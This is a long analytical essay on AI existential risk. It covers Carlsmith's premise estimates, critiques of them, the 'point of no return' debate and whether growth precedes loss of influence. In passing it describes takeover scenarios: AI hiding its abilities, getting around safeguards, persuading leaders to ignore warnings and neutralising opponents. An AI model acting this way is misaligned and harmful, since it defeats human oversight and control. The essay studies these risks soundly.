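*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives a way to compare the probability that advanced AI arrives with the probability of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe into six premises about what happens by 2070. In 2021 he estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

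| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
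| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and highly damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premise in the top row is roughly that advanced AI arrives. "Advanced capabilities" here means beating the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The premise doesn't exactly match transformative AI, because Carlsmith also requires the systems to make plans and understand power. A program that designed new materials but did neither might transform industry without satisfying the premise.

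The other five premises carry the argument from arrival to catastrophe. Together they come to

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

So in 2021, Carlsmith thought that if such AI became feasible by 2070, it had about an 8 percent chance of leading to this kind of catastrophe by then. By his estimates, someone planning for the AI's arrival would have been preparing for an event about 13 times as likely as the catastrophe.

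The calculation also shows that a forecast of when the systems will arrive tells us only a little about the risk. If Carlsmith had been certain that the systems would be feasible, his total would have risen only from 5 to 8 percent. If he had instead raised his probability that safe systems would be hard to build from 40 to 80 percent, the total would have doubled. Evidence about that difficulty has to come from studying how AI systems behave, not from trends in computing power or economic growth.

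These numbers are out of date. Carlsmith gave them before ChatGPT existed, and by May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10 percent. Expecting AI sooner does not explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only to 8 percent. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise.

Carlsmith also didn't mean his total to cover all existential risk from AI. He says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. He doesn't assess what anyone could do about the risk he estimates, or how that work would compare with work on other problems, so a planner who accepted all his figures would still have to ask those questions.

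### Disputed premises and the proposed checkpoints

A long chain of premises gives critics many places to object. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces two widely read warnings published that year to the same argument, that an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence, which has lethal goals. That argument fails if any step is wrong. But Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided relying on superintelligence, and Carlsmith puts less weight than others on AI rapidly improving itself, so refuting it would leave much of their case intact.

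Some of the premises are also hard to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with a set of related claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can investigate this in existing models, but they can't run a comparable test of whether AI would permanently disempower humanity, because a positive result would be the catastrophe. The category's defenders therefore have to rely on argument for the last steps. This is a serious weakness when they ask for money that could go to problems with a measurable record.

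*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely. It rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. The essay also argues that a superintelligence would probably want to keep people alive, because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs.

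They propose watching for "checkpoints", developments that would make the threat more realistic and give people time to intervene:

- *Automated supply chains*: machines run everything AI needs, from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories, without human workers.
- *Autonomous weapons*: governments build autonomous systems able to cause mass destruction or wage biological warfare.
- *AI infrastructure*: people keep expanding the data centres and energy supplies that AI uses.

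The checkpoints help with the problem of testing, because anyone can observe a mine or a data centre. The supply-chain checkpoint is also relevant to transformative AI, because an economy that ran without human workers would be transformative by any definition. If Richards and colleagues are right, then, planners who track transformative AI would get their warning in time.

However, the checkpoints only work if a system protects its own future. A virus may kill the host it needs, and a badly designed AI system might be no more careful. The Devonian plants actually support Critch and Krueger's case, since they show that something can cause mass extinction without being intelligent. Critch and Krueger also warn that a system might hide its abilities, either because developers had unintentionally selected for systems that seem harmless or because it had learned to get around their safeguards.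 Inspectors watching the supply chain could then miss a danger developing elsewhere.

Persuasion is a harder case for the essay. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could try to manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies now do against phishing. These measures would help against today's scams, but they are much less reassuring against a system that, by assumption, outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task.

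Richards and colleagues also compare concern about AI extinction with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. They are right that this is a bad way to set priorities. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss, because a 5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment would be alarming by any ordinary standard. They draw another comparison with asteroids, which governments spend little on because a large strike is so unlikely. Both comparisons persuade only readers who already think the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny.

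### Whether it distracts from present harms

Richards and colleagues would let research on existential risk continue, but they object to making it a global priority. They fear that doing so would draw institutions' limited money and attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. That could happen even if the existential risk is real.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Across the experiments, people worried much more about harms such as bias, misinformation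 and job losses than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the objection, that each new worry pushes out an old one. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it to argue that concerns about AI generally reinforce each other. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage, and the participants did not have to divide a budget. Richards and colleagues were largely worried about regulators and researchers, who have to choose which risks to prioritize.

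The events of 2023 offer some evidence about those choices. Public attention to AI extinction rose sharply that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and two widely signed statements. If this had crowded out concern about present harms, the organisations working on those harms should have lost attention or money soon afterwards. Google searches for these organisations and their best-known advocates mostly held steady or rose.

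In a simple causal model of searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk is associated with a rise of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of about 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero. These figures are weak evidence because the model assumes that no hidden factor drives interest in both existential risk and the other search topics, which is unlikely.

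Funding is stronger evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the objection better, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned topics related to existential risk, although the organisers said other forums were better suited to problems such as bias. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so grants awarded in 2023 can't rule out a slower shift in later years.

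Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people worried about extinction should stop getting angry with colleagues who work on smaller harms. He saw both groups as trying to persuade computer scientists to admit that their work could do damage. There may also be a practical reason to follow his advice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. An organisation could choose research to prevent an existential catastrophe and still talk to the public mainly about everyday harms.

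## The case for tracking the point of no return, and the difficulty of defining it

A catastrophe can become unavoidable before it happens. People who plan for the day AI transforms the economy or seizes power may therefore finish their work too late to help. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that people trying to reduce AI risk should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He called this the point of no return (PONR).

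The idea of a point of no return kept coming up when Kokotajlo talked with people about their careers. They reasoned that if AI might take over soon, they shouldn't choose a career that takes many years to produce results. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought they were using the wrong deadline. Most people who hear "AI takeover" picture AI systems in firm political control of the world, ordering humans about and holding a monopoly on violence. He thought people could run out of useful options well before that, and possibly years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI.

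Part of the case for tracking the point of no return is close to a truism, since nobody can prevent an event that has become certain. Kokotajlo calls the idea obvious but underappreciated. The claim that the point of no return might come long before a takeover needs support. The length of the gap matters because if people lost their influence five years before a takeover, a research programme that finished one year before it would be four years too late. If they lost it only an hour before, it would hardly matter which date they planned around.

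### Three ways to run out of time

Kokotajlo supports the claim with three imagined cases. In one, a developer has built a superhuman, agentic AGI and keeps it in a "box", isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon have their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Once they deploy an unaligned system, the developer can oppose it only with another unaligned system. The AI might need years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return has already passed.

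Whether the point of no return has passed depends on how far behind the developer's competitors are. If they are three months behind, and it would take two years to persuade them or to learn how to align the system, the developer has no good options left. A three-year lead would give it enough time. Whether the point has passed also depends on who is trying to stop the competitors, because a government might still be able to close their data centres when a safety researcher could do nothing.

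In another case, there is no superhuman system, but companies have built many weak and narrow AI systems into the economy, and a slow takeoff has begun. AI's abilities are improving much faster than the techniques for making it safe. AI is making so much money that its political supporters can block any attempt to slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. The people worried about risk wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement when there was less opposition.

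In Kokotajlo's last case, AI isn't very capable yet, except at changing people's minds. Powerful ideological factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI risk, so they also have better persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people trying to reduce the risk could lose their influence even if the rest of the world stays the same, because their community might fall apart or become worse at working out what is true.

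The loss is more final in some of these cases than in others. The developer with the boxed AGI has almost nothing left to try, but in the other two cases, a financial crash could weaken the AI industry's political support, or a scandal could discredit the factions. Kokotajlo's wording covers both kinds of loss. He describes the date as the time when it is "too late for us to change the direction" of events, but also as the time when "we have significantly less influence" than before. The second description does not imply the first, because a group with a fifth of its former influence can still change something. If its members believe it is too late, they may stop trying.

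Losing influence over a risk also does not make the catastrophe certain. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, and nothing a group does can raise or lower it. The group has passed its point of no return, but the future will probably still turn out well. A forecast that many people will pass such a point by 2030 is therefore not a forecast that a catastrophe will follow.

### Ord's remark and other causes of lost influence

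Kokotajlo builds on Ord's remark about dating existential catastrophes. The date is fairly clear if humanity goes extinct or suffers an irrevocable collapse. But the effects of climate change are very delayed, so people could pass the point of no return long before the worst damage. Ord recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than on when the damage occurs.

Similarly, by Greaves's test, passing a point of no return would itself be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of the expected value of humanity's future, even if the visible damage came years later.

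However, Ord was talking about what humanity can do, whereas Kokotajlo's "we" is the much smaller group of people working to reduce AI risk. If a government stopped listening to outside researchers and then solved the problem with its own staff, the researchers would have lost their influence, but humanity's prospects would have improved. Anyone using the term has to specify whose ability they mean.

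In a later note, Kokotajlo also separated AI-induced points of no return from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff concern only the AI-induced kind. Someone deciding whether to spend years at graduate school should consider both, because a war could make the degree useless for reducing AI risk just as AI could. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will bring about a point of no return before she graduates, and an independent 10 percent chance that something else will. The chance that at least one of them happens is

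1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 37 percent

The two kinds can overlap. If someone uses an AI tool to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic leaves governments unable to regulate AI, then AI and the pandemic both caused the loss. Treating the two kinds as independent would then give the wrong total.

### The crucial period

In December 2020, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* used the point of no return to propose a new definition of takeoff speed. Many people followed Christiano in calling a takeoff slow if world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Kokotajlo wanted a definition based on the conditions people would face while they could still reduce the risk.

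He therefore defined the "crucial period" as the time leading up to the first major AI-induced potential point of no return. There may be several such points, so he also suggested combining the periods before each of them. He wanted to know five things about this time:

- *Warning shots*: whether smaller failures happen before the catastrophic ones, so that people can learn from them.
- *Heterogeneity*: whether the important AI systems are diverse, or are all adapted copies of one trained model.
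- *Risk awareness*: whether many more people have become much more worried about AI.
- *Multipolarity*: whether many projects are advancing AI's abilities, or only a few.
- *Craziness*: whether so many important things are happening so fast that the strategic situation no longer resembles what people expected.

The more of these conditions hold, the slower Kokotajlo would call the takeoff. He accepts that nobody could use this definition to settle a bet, but he would rather start with a vague definition of what matters and sharpen it than adopt a precise definition of something else. He also likes that his definition makes people ask whether some of the conditions could hold without the others. For instance, there could be many leading projects while the public remained unconcerned.

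A "slow" takeoff in this sense isn't necessarily safer. Warning shots and awareness of risk should usually help. A variety of systems should help too, because they are less likely to all share a flaw. But having more leading projects means there are more people to persuade, the problem that defeats the cautious developer in Kokotajlo's case of the boxed AGI. General upheaval might make politicians more open to new ideas or leave them no time to consider any. So it is more useful to consider the five features separately than to combine them into a measure of speed.

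One commenter suggested adding foreseeability as a feature. This condition would fail if someone built an AI with a transformative ability when most influential people thought this was very unlikely to happen within a year. The commenter also disliked the term "warning shot", because people fire real warning shots deliberately, to communicate a threat. Kokotajlo agreed about the term and liked the idea of adding foreseeability, though he wondered whether to merge it with an existing feature.

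Planners can't be sure a warning shot would help them. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any warnings are unlikely to be clear, and that plenty of signs already exist for people who know where to look. On this view, even a starker warning would help much more if people had prepared for it.

A warning could also do so much damage that people could not respond to it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a severe pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI. Governments would be busy dealing with the sick and the economic damage, while AI companies might carry on at nearly the same pace. The disaster could then push society past a point of no return instead of prompting governments to act. People also might not trace the pandemic to AI, in which case it would hardly be a warning shot in Kokotajlo's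 terms, since nobody would have learned the relevant lesson.

The term "crunch time" is similar to "crucial period". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said that the whole human species was already in crunch time. Another writer took this to mean the present century and called the last few months or years "final crunch time", but later regretted the name because readers hadn't remembered the distinction. Kokotajlo's term has the advantage of stating what the period leads up to, but its clarity depends on how clearly "point of no return" is defined.

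### The falling ball

In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover*, one critic accepted that people have to act before an outcome occurs, but objected to treating the point of no return as a feature of the world. The critic argued that it belongs to somebody's plan for changing the world and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

The critic's example is a falling ball with a mass of 1 kg. If someone drops it from rest and we ignore air resistance, it gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. (The comment speaks of force, but the quantity that builds up in this way is momentum.) After t seconds its momentum is

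p = 1 × 9.8 × t

A net that can stop at most 19.6 kg·m/s therefore can't catch the ball after it has fallen for more than 2 seconds, and one that can stop 49 kg·m/s can't catch it after more than 5. No one can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing the net's strength. The critic adds that it would be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the net's strength determines that point.

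A ball dropped from 200 metres lands after about 6.4 seconds, no matter what net anyone has. The critic argues that an AI takeover would likewise be a physical event whose date a historian could record, but that the date on which it became too late to prevent one depends on many further assumptions about who might have done what.

Kokotajlo agreed with the substance of this. He replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", meaning a group or even a single person with some influence that could shrink drastically. Another commenter noted that the post's opening already defines the point by what people trying to reduce risk can do. This is a fair defence, but the definition still doesn't list the interventions available to the group.

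In the ball example, the point of no return is a matter of fact, not opinion. The net can stop at most 19.6 kg·m/s, so it fails after 2 seconds, and anyone who believes it will work after 4 seconds is wrong. Similarly, there could be a date after which a government can no longer halt a training run, and that date would not depend on what we thought, even if we couldn't work it out.

The critic's rejoinder is harder to answer. The critic expects influence over something as complicated as the future of AI to decline continuously, so probably no one could point to an event and say "that's when it all went wrong". Such an event would be surprising and need its own explanation. On this view, people who are pessimistic about alignment and expect advanced AI soon should think that most of the loss has already happened. Some of it happened when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert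 Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

Kokotajlo had written that people might lose their influence gradually and that the loss might have begun years ago. The critic thought he had treated this as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant to measure the loss against the influence people have today. He said they may have had far more five years ago, but the point of no return comes when they lose most of what remains. He also offered to describe the single date as a "clarifying toy model" if the post went further in the forum's annual review.

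Other commenters raised problems that neither of them had settled. One compared the idea to a film in which people must blow up an asteroid early enough for it to miss the Earth. The last moment when the explosion would work clearly comes before the moment of impact. But the commenter also pointed out that if "could" covers anything physically possible, there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always type the code for a friendly AI. The definition should count only actions that people could find and carry out in practice.

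Influence therefore depends partly on knowledge, which can grow. Another commenter wrote that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that later they will know more and be able to do more. Researchers may be better able to make a system safe when they can study it than when they have to guess what it will be like. So a group's influence might rise for several years before it falls.

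### A formal reading

The following is a reconstruction. Neither Kokotajlo nor his critic wrote it down, but it shows what they disagree about. Let V(t) be the largest cut in the risk, in percentage points, that a given group can still achieve if it acts from time t with the means available to it. The point of no return is the earliest time at which

V(t) ≤ k × V(0)

where V(0) is the cut the group could achieve by starting today, and k is the share of that ability below which we say that most of it has gone.

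Suppose that a research group and a government could each cut the risk by 10 points today. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | 50% cut-off | 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research group** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| **Government** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 | Year 4 | After year 4 |

Two members of the research group could agree on every figure and still place the point of no return a year apart if one set the cut-off at 50 percent and the other at 20. The choice of group matters more than the cut-off. By year 2 the researchers have lost half of their ability to reduce the risk, but the government has lost only a tenth, so announcing then that it was too late would be bad advice for the government.

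On this reconstruction, the critic's point about continuity depends on the shape of V. If a group's figures were instead 10, 9, 9, 1 and 1, any cut-off from 10 to 89 percent would give year 3, and hardly anyone would argue about the definition. If V declined steadily, as the critic roughly expects, each cut-off would give a different date. In the case of the boxed AGI, V would fall more abruptly, because the developer loses nearly everything when competitors catch up. Both shapes are possible, and people with different means of reducing the risk may face different ones.

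Kokotajlo's answer, to measure from today, means that the point of no return keeps moving later. In year 0, the 50 percent cut-off puts the research group's point of no return at year 2. When year 2 arrives, the group can still cut the risk by 5 points, so half of its current ability is 2.5, and the new point of no return is year 3. In year 3, the group can still cut the risk by 2 points, half of which is 1, and the point moves to year 4. The group has lost most of its influence, but its point of no return is always in the future. Measuring from today is reasonable for someone deciding what to do next, but it doesn't work for a forecast, because checking a forecast requires a fixed starting date.

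The definition needs two more conditions. First, it should apply only while a large risk remains, because V also falls when people solve the problem. If researchers found a dependable way to align AI in year 2 and the remaining risk dropped to half a point, nobody could cut it by more than half a point, and V would be low enough to count as a point of no return. Second, the definition should require that V stays low, since V can recover, as when a group that loses an election wins the next one.

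Even with a careful definition, forecasts of a point of no return would be hard to check. Kokotajlo once put the chance of crossing an AI-induced point of no return within five years at about 20 percent, and said he would move his timelines back accordingly if this didn't seem to have happened by then. But people could pass such a point without noticing. In his persuasion case, many would think they had simply changed their minds. Five apparently normal years would therefore be weaker evidence against a point of no return than against an economic boom or the release of an AGI, which people would be much more likely to notice.

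Dissatisfaction with the term continued. A later post from September 2022, titled "Replacement for PONR concept", links to *The date of AI Takeover*.

### Hard and soft points of no return

In 2025, another writer on the forum distinguished two points of no return. At the *hard* point, AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. At the *soft* point, people could still turn them off but won't want to, perhaps because the systems are too closely tied to the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's romantic relationships. The writer thinks the soft point is underrated, is roughly as hard to reverse, and will quite likely come first.

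The hard point resembles the threshold for Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI, while the soft point is closer to practical irreversibility, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate with electricity. People refuse to give up electricity largely because it is good for them, so a soft point need not be bad. Dependence on AI would threaten humanity only if the systems were also dangerous or were slowly taking away people's influence.

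This proposal does what the falling-ball critic asked for, because it names a specific intervention, humanity switching the systems off. But other interventions could stop being possible at other times. Governments might still be able to shut down every data centre after they have lost the chance to agree on rules for what replaces them.

One commenter thought the soft point of no return had clearly passed already. Another discussed GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5, then brought back for paying customers because the public liked it. This shows that users can become attached to a system and that a company may give in to them. It is weak evidence of a soft point of no return, since OpenAI could have refused and keeping one chatbot available is very different from being unable to give up AI.

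The commenter who mentioned GPT-4o preferred to place the point of no return at the moment when even powerful people can no longer discover that a system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. In one ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as a forecast in the form of a scenario, people clear a misaligned system called Agent-4 of suspicion, and the commenter puts the point there. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the commenter would put it earlier, at decisions such as using too little computing power to check whether the system was aligned. In both versions, the point is a human decision that may look routine at the time.

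In the full essay, the soft point of no return arrives when there is no longer enough "geopolitical will" to turn the systems off. A different objection, raised by a commenter, is that political will can return, so its absence today doesn't show that it is gone for good. The essay's author thinks some chances have already passed, such as the chance for a single G20 country to make banning superintelligence its priority. The commenter disagreed. China's leader might order a secret study, conclude that he could stop superintelligence, and demand international negotiations under threat of war. In a democracy, mass unemployment caused by AI might bring opponents of AI to power.

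The author replied that he or she had worded the idea badly, and that the soft point comes when companies and AI systems have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains, not just when nobody wants to regulate AI. The objector conceded that the idea might still be a useful first approximation.

The reply keeps the concept usable but makes it much harder to show that anyone has reached the point of no return. A vote against regulation, or a government's enthusiasm for AI, is evidence about what people want now. To show that they could no longer change course, we would need evidence about their institutions. For example, officials might depend on AI companies for all their information about AI, or the AI systems that run a country's defences might have no human replacements. The commenter's scenarios describe a few conceivable ways back, which count against the claim that such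 a point has passed but don't show that any of them is likely to work.

### Which uses of the term hold up

The concept is still useful as advice about deadlines, despite all of these objections. A planner can ask who would use a piece of work and when they would need it without believing that all of humanity shares a single point of no return. The critic who used the falling-ball example accepted this much from the start.

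The idea of a crucial period also remains fairly useful if influence is lost gradually. The loss still happens over some years, and people can ask whether there will be warning shots or a rush of new projects during that time without knowing exactly when it ends.

A forecast such as "the point of no return will come in 2029" is much less useful on its own, because answers can't be compared unless forecasters specify the group, the interventions, the cut-off and the starting date. Two people could otherwise disagree by years because one was thinking about independent researchers and the other about the United States government. The hard point is the easiest to state precisely, but it may also come last, and a planner who waited for signs of it could fail to notice that many better options had already gone.

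The term "point of no return" is least useful for explaining the past. If influence has gradually declined since Wiener's time, then choosing one lab's founding or one election as the moment of failure mostly reflects which intervention the speaker wishes someone had tried.

Planners could avoid much of this difficulty by estimating when particular opportunities will end. For example, experts on law, computing and AI could investigate and debate the last year in which a government could halt a training run without the company's cooperation. They would need to estimate separately the last year in which researchers could persuade the leading developers to delay a release, since the two years are probably different.

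## Whether a point of no return would come before economic transformation

Economic growth is an obvious sign to watch for anyone who wants to know when particular opportunities will end. A boom will be an early warning if AI reliably speeds up growth before it takes away people's influence. Otherwise, people who wait for a boom could wait too long.

Many people have used economic growth to predict when transformative AI will arrive. In David Roodman's model of world output, the median date for output reaching infinity is 2047, and Kokotajlo used this to calculate a median date of 2037 for transformative AI. Others told him that transformative AI was very unlikely because growth had been stagnating, or that it must be at least five years away because AI would otherwise already be raising output. In his 2020 essay against growth measures, Kokotajlo argues that all of these inferences are unreliable.

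### Two effects, each with its own delay

Kokotajlo claims that faster growth would result from better AI. He thinks other possible causes, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, are unlikely to speed up the world economy in the next twenty years. He therefore thinks that using growth to predict AI is backwards, like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

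An AI-induced point of no return would be an effect of better AI too. In both cases AI first has to acquire certain abilities, and then some time passes before those abilities have their effect. In symbols,

T_growth = A_growth + L_growth

T_PONR = A_PONR + L_PONR

where A is the date on which AI has the necessary abilities and L is the delay that follows. Suppose that AI able to transform the economy exists in 2028 but takes five years to spread, while AI able to neutralise its opponents arrives in 2030 and needs only one year. Growth then takes off in 2033, two years after the point of no return, even though the economically valuable AI came first.

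Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to match, because they would have to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. That is fair, but uncertainty about four quantities only shows that the dates could be far apart, not which would come first, and he accepts in the essay that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. He later went further in a review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version of the essay, writing that the point of no return will probably come first and that most AI risk lies in such cases. That stronger claim depends on how plausible his particular scenarios are.

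### How the point of no return could come first

Kokotajlo lists nine scenarios, several of which share a mechanism.

AI might acquire the skills of politics or war before the skills needed to speed up a whole economy. Researchers have been wrong before about which skills would be hard for machines. Destruction might require even less skill. Kokotajlo says dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. "Dozens" looks too high, because killing everyone or preventing recovery would be hard, but the comparison is reasonable, since destroying an economy takes fewer abilities than running one.

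Cost could also make the point of no return come before economic transformation, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant adviser, but AI that transforms the economy has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people. It neutralises its opponents, and the point of no return passes. It is still too expensive to do much for the economy, so world output grows gradually for years afterwards.

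AI may be slow to spread through the economy because companies have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Yudkowsky adds that regulators could keep AI out of much of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he has seriously suggested AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Research could also move faster than deployment. By the time one generation of tools has pushed economic growth above 3 percent a year, AI may have helped to invent several better generations, one of them dangerous. Annual growth might then jump from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

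Governments might also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, so it would add little to economic output however capable the systems were.

The remaining mechanism is damage to people's judgement. An AI system with the wrong goals could cause a point of no return without conquering anyone, by persuading the people in charge to ignore warnings. Kokotajlo thinks this could be easy, because in 2020 the warnings came from a small group of researchers whom many high-status people already dismissed. A company that thought the risks were exaggerated could use AI with no goals of its own to do the same thing. Kokotajlo's earlier case of persuasion tools and tribal politics is another example of this mechanism.

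He also includes a very fast takeoff, in which all the important skills arrive together and growth accelerates shortly after the point of no return, and a category for scenarios he hasn't thought of. He argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. If five of them were independent and had a 10 percent chance each, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. They aren't independent, though, because several need slow deployment and would all become less likely if AI products spread quickly. Someone who disagrees with him could also write an equally long list of ways for growth to come first.

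### The European precedent

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. People usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Yet by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In the year 1000, nobody could have predicted which part of the world would come to dominate the rest. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change the outcome, although world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

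Christiano once described a slow takeoff as the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. If AI followed the same pattern, people could lose most of their influence that long before growth became obvious.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because growth may already have been accelerating. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Before industrialisation most extra output went to feeding extra people, so population is a rough guide to output. Even 0.14 percent a year appears fast by earlier standards. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied output more than 4,000 times, while the usual rough estimates put the actual increase at about 50 times. An observer in 1700 with good statistics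 for Britain might well have noticed that growth had sped up.

Kokotajlo answered that, judging by his figures for world output, an observer could not have been fairly sure of a new trend until 1700, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. But he accepted that the industrial revolution supports his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should accelerate there first.

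His essay mentions other weaknesses. History offers many possible analogies, and it isn't clear what would correspond to an AI system with the wrong goals. The conquered peoples lost to other humans, who had their own economies, armies and diseases. The example shows that a group can lose control of its future while world growth looks normal, but it can't show how likely that is with AI.

### The case that growth comes first

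Christiano expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over four years before it doubles over one, and over eight years before it doubles over two. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9 percent a year and a four-year doubling about 19 percent, so on this view the world would go through several years of plainly abnormal growth before the most extreme changes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this would give governments time to respond and let researchers test systems slightly below human level before anyone built stronger ones. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

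His main reason is that whoever can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse but still valuable one earlier. Yudkowsky answers with the nuclear bomb, which had no half-working predecessor that destroyed half a city, and with human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so that ability could improve suddenly once it started to matter. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve steadily.

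That is a good reply for economically useful abilities, but it may not cover dangerous ones. Christiano himself says that features of a technology can change very quickly when nobody is optimising for them. For example, an AI trained to write good software could become good at breaking into computers as a by-product, and the danger could then jump even while the AI's usefulness rose smoothly.

Yudkowsky adds that growth figures would understate what AI could do if a capable system hid its abilities. A system that expected to become powerful enough to defeat humanity a year later would do best to seem mediocre until then.

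After the essay appeared, Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought AI products would need much less development time than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions existed. This is the most direct answer to Kokotajlo, because it implies that L_growth is short. The argument is stronger for software, which a company can send to millions of customers in a day, than for robots, power stations and hospitals.

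Another argument for growth coming first is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe. AI could do billing, translation and drug design long before it could take over a government. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up world growth would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that by then AI might well be able to bring about at least one point of no return. Both the 30 percent figure and the claim that this much automation would be enough for a point of no return are his guesses.

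Davidson puts the value of AI at the start of takeoff at $10 trillion a year, a tenth of world output. If firms adopted this AI over two years, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, which would be obvious. Over ten years it would add about one point, which people might mistake for an ordinary boom. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares his three-year takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down, and reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that takeoff. Firms that took ten years to adopt the early systems would therefore be using AI far less capable than the latest.

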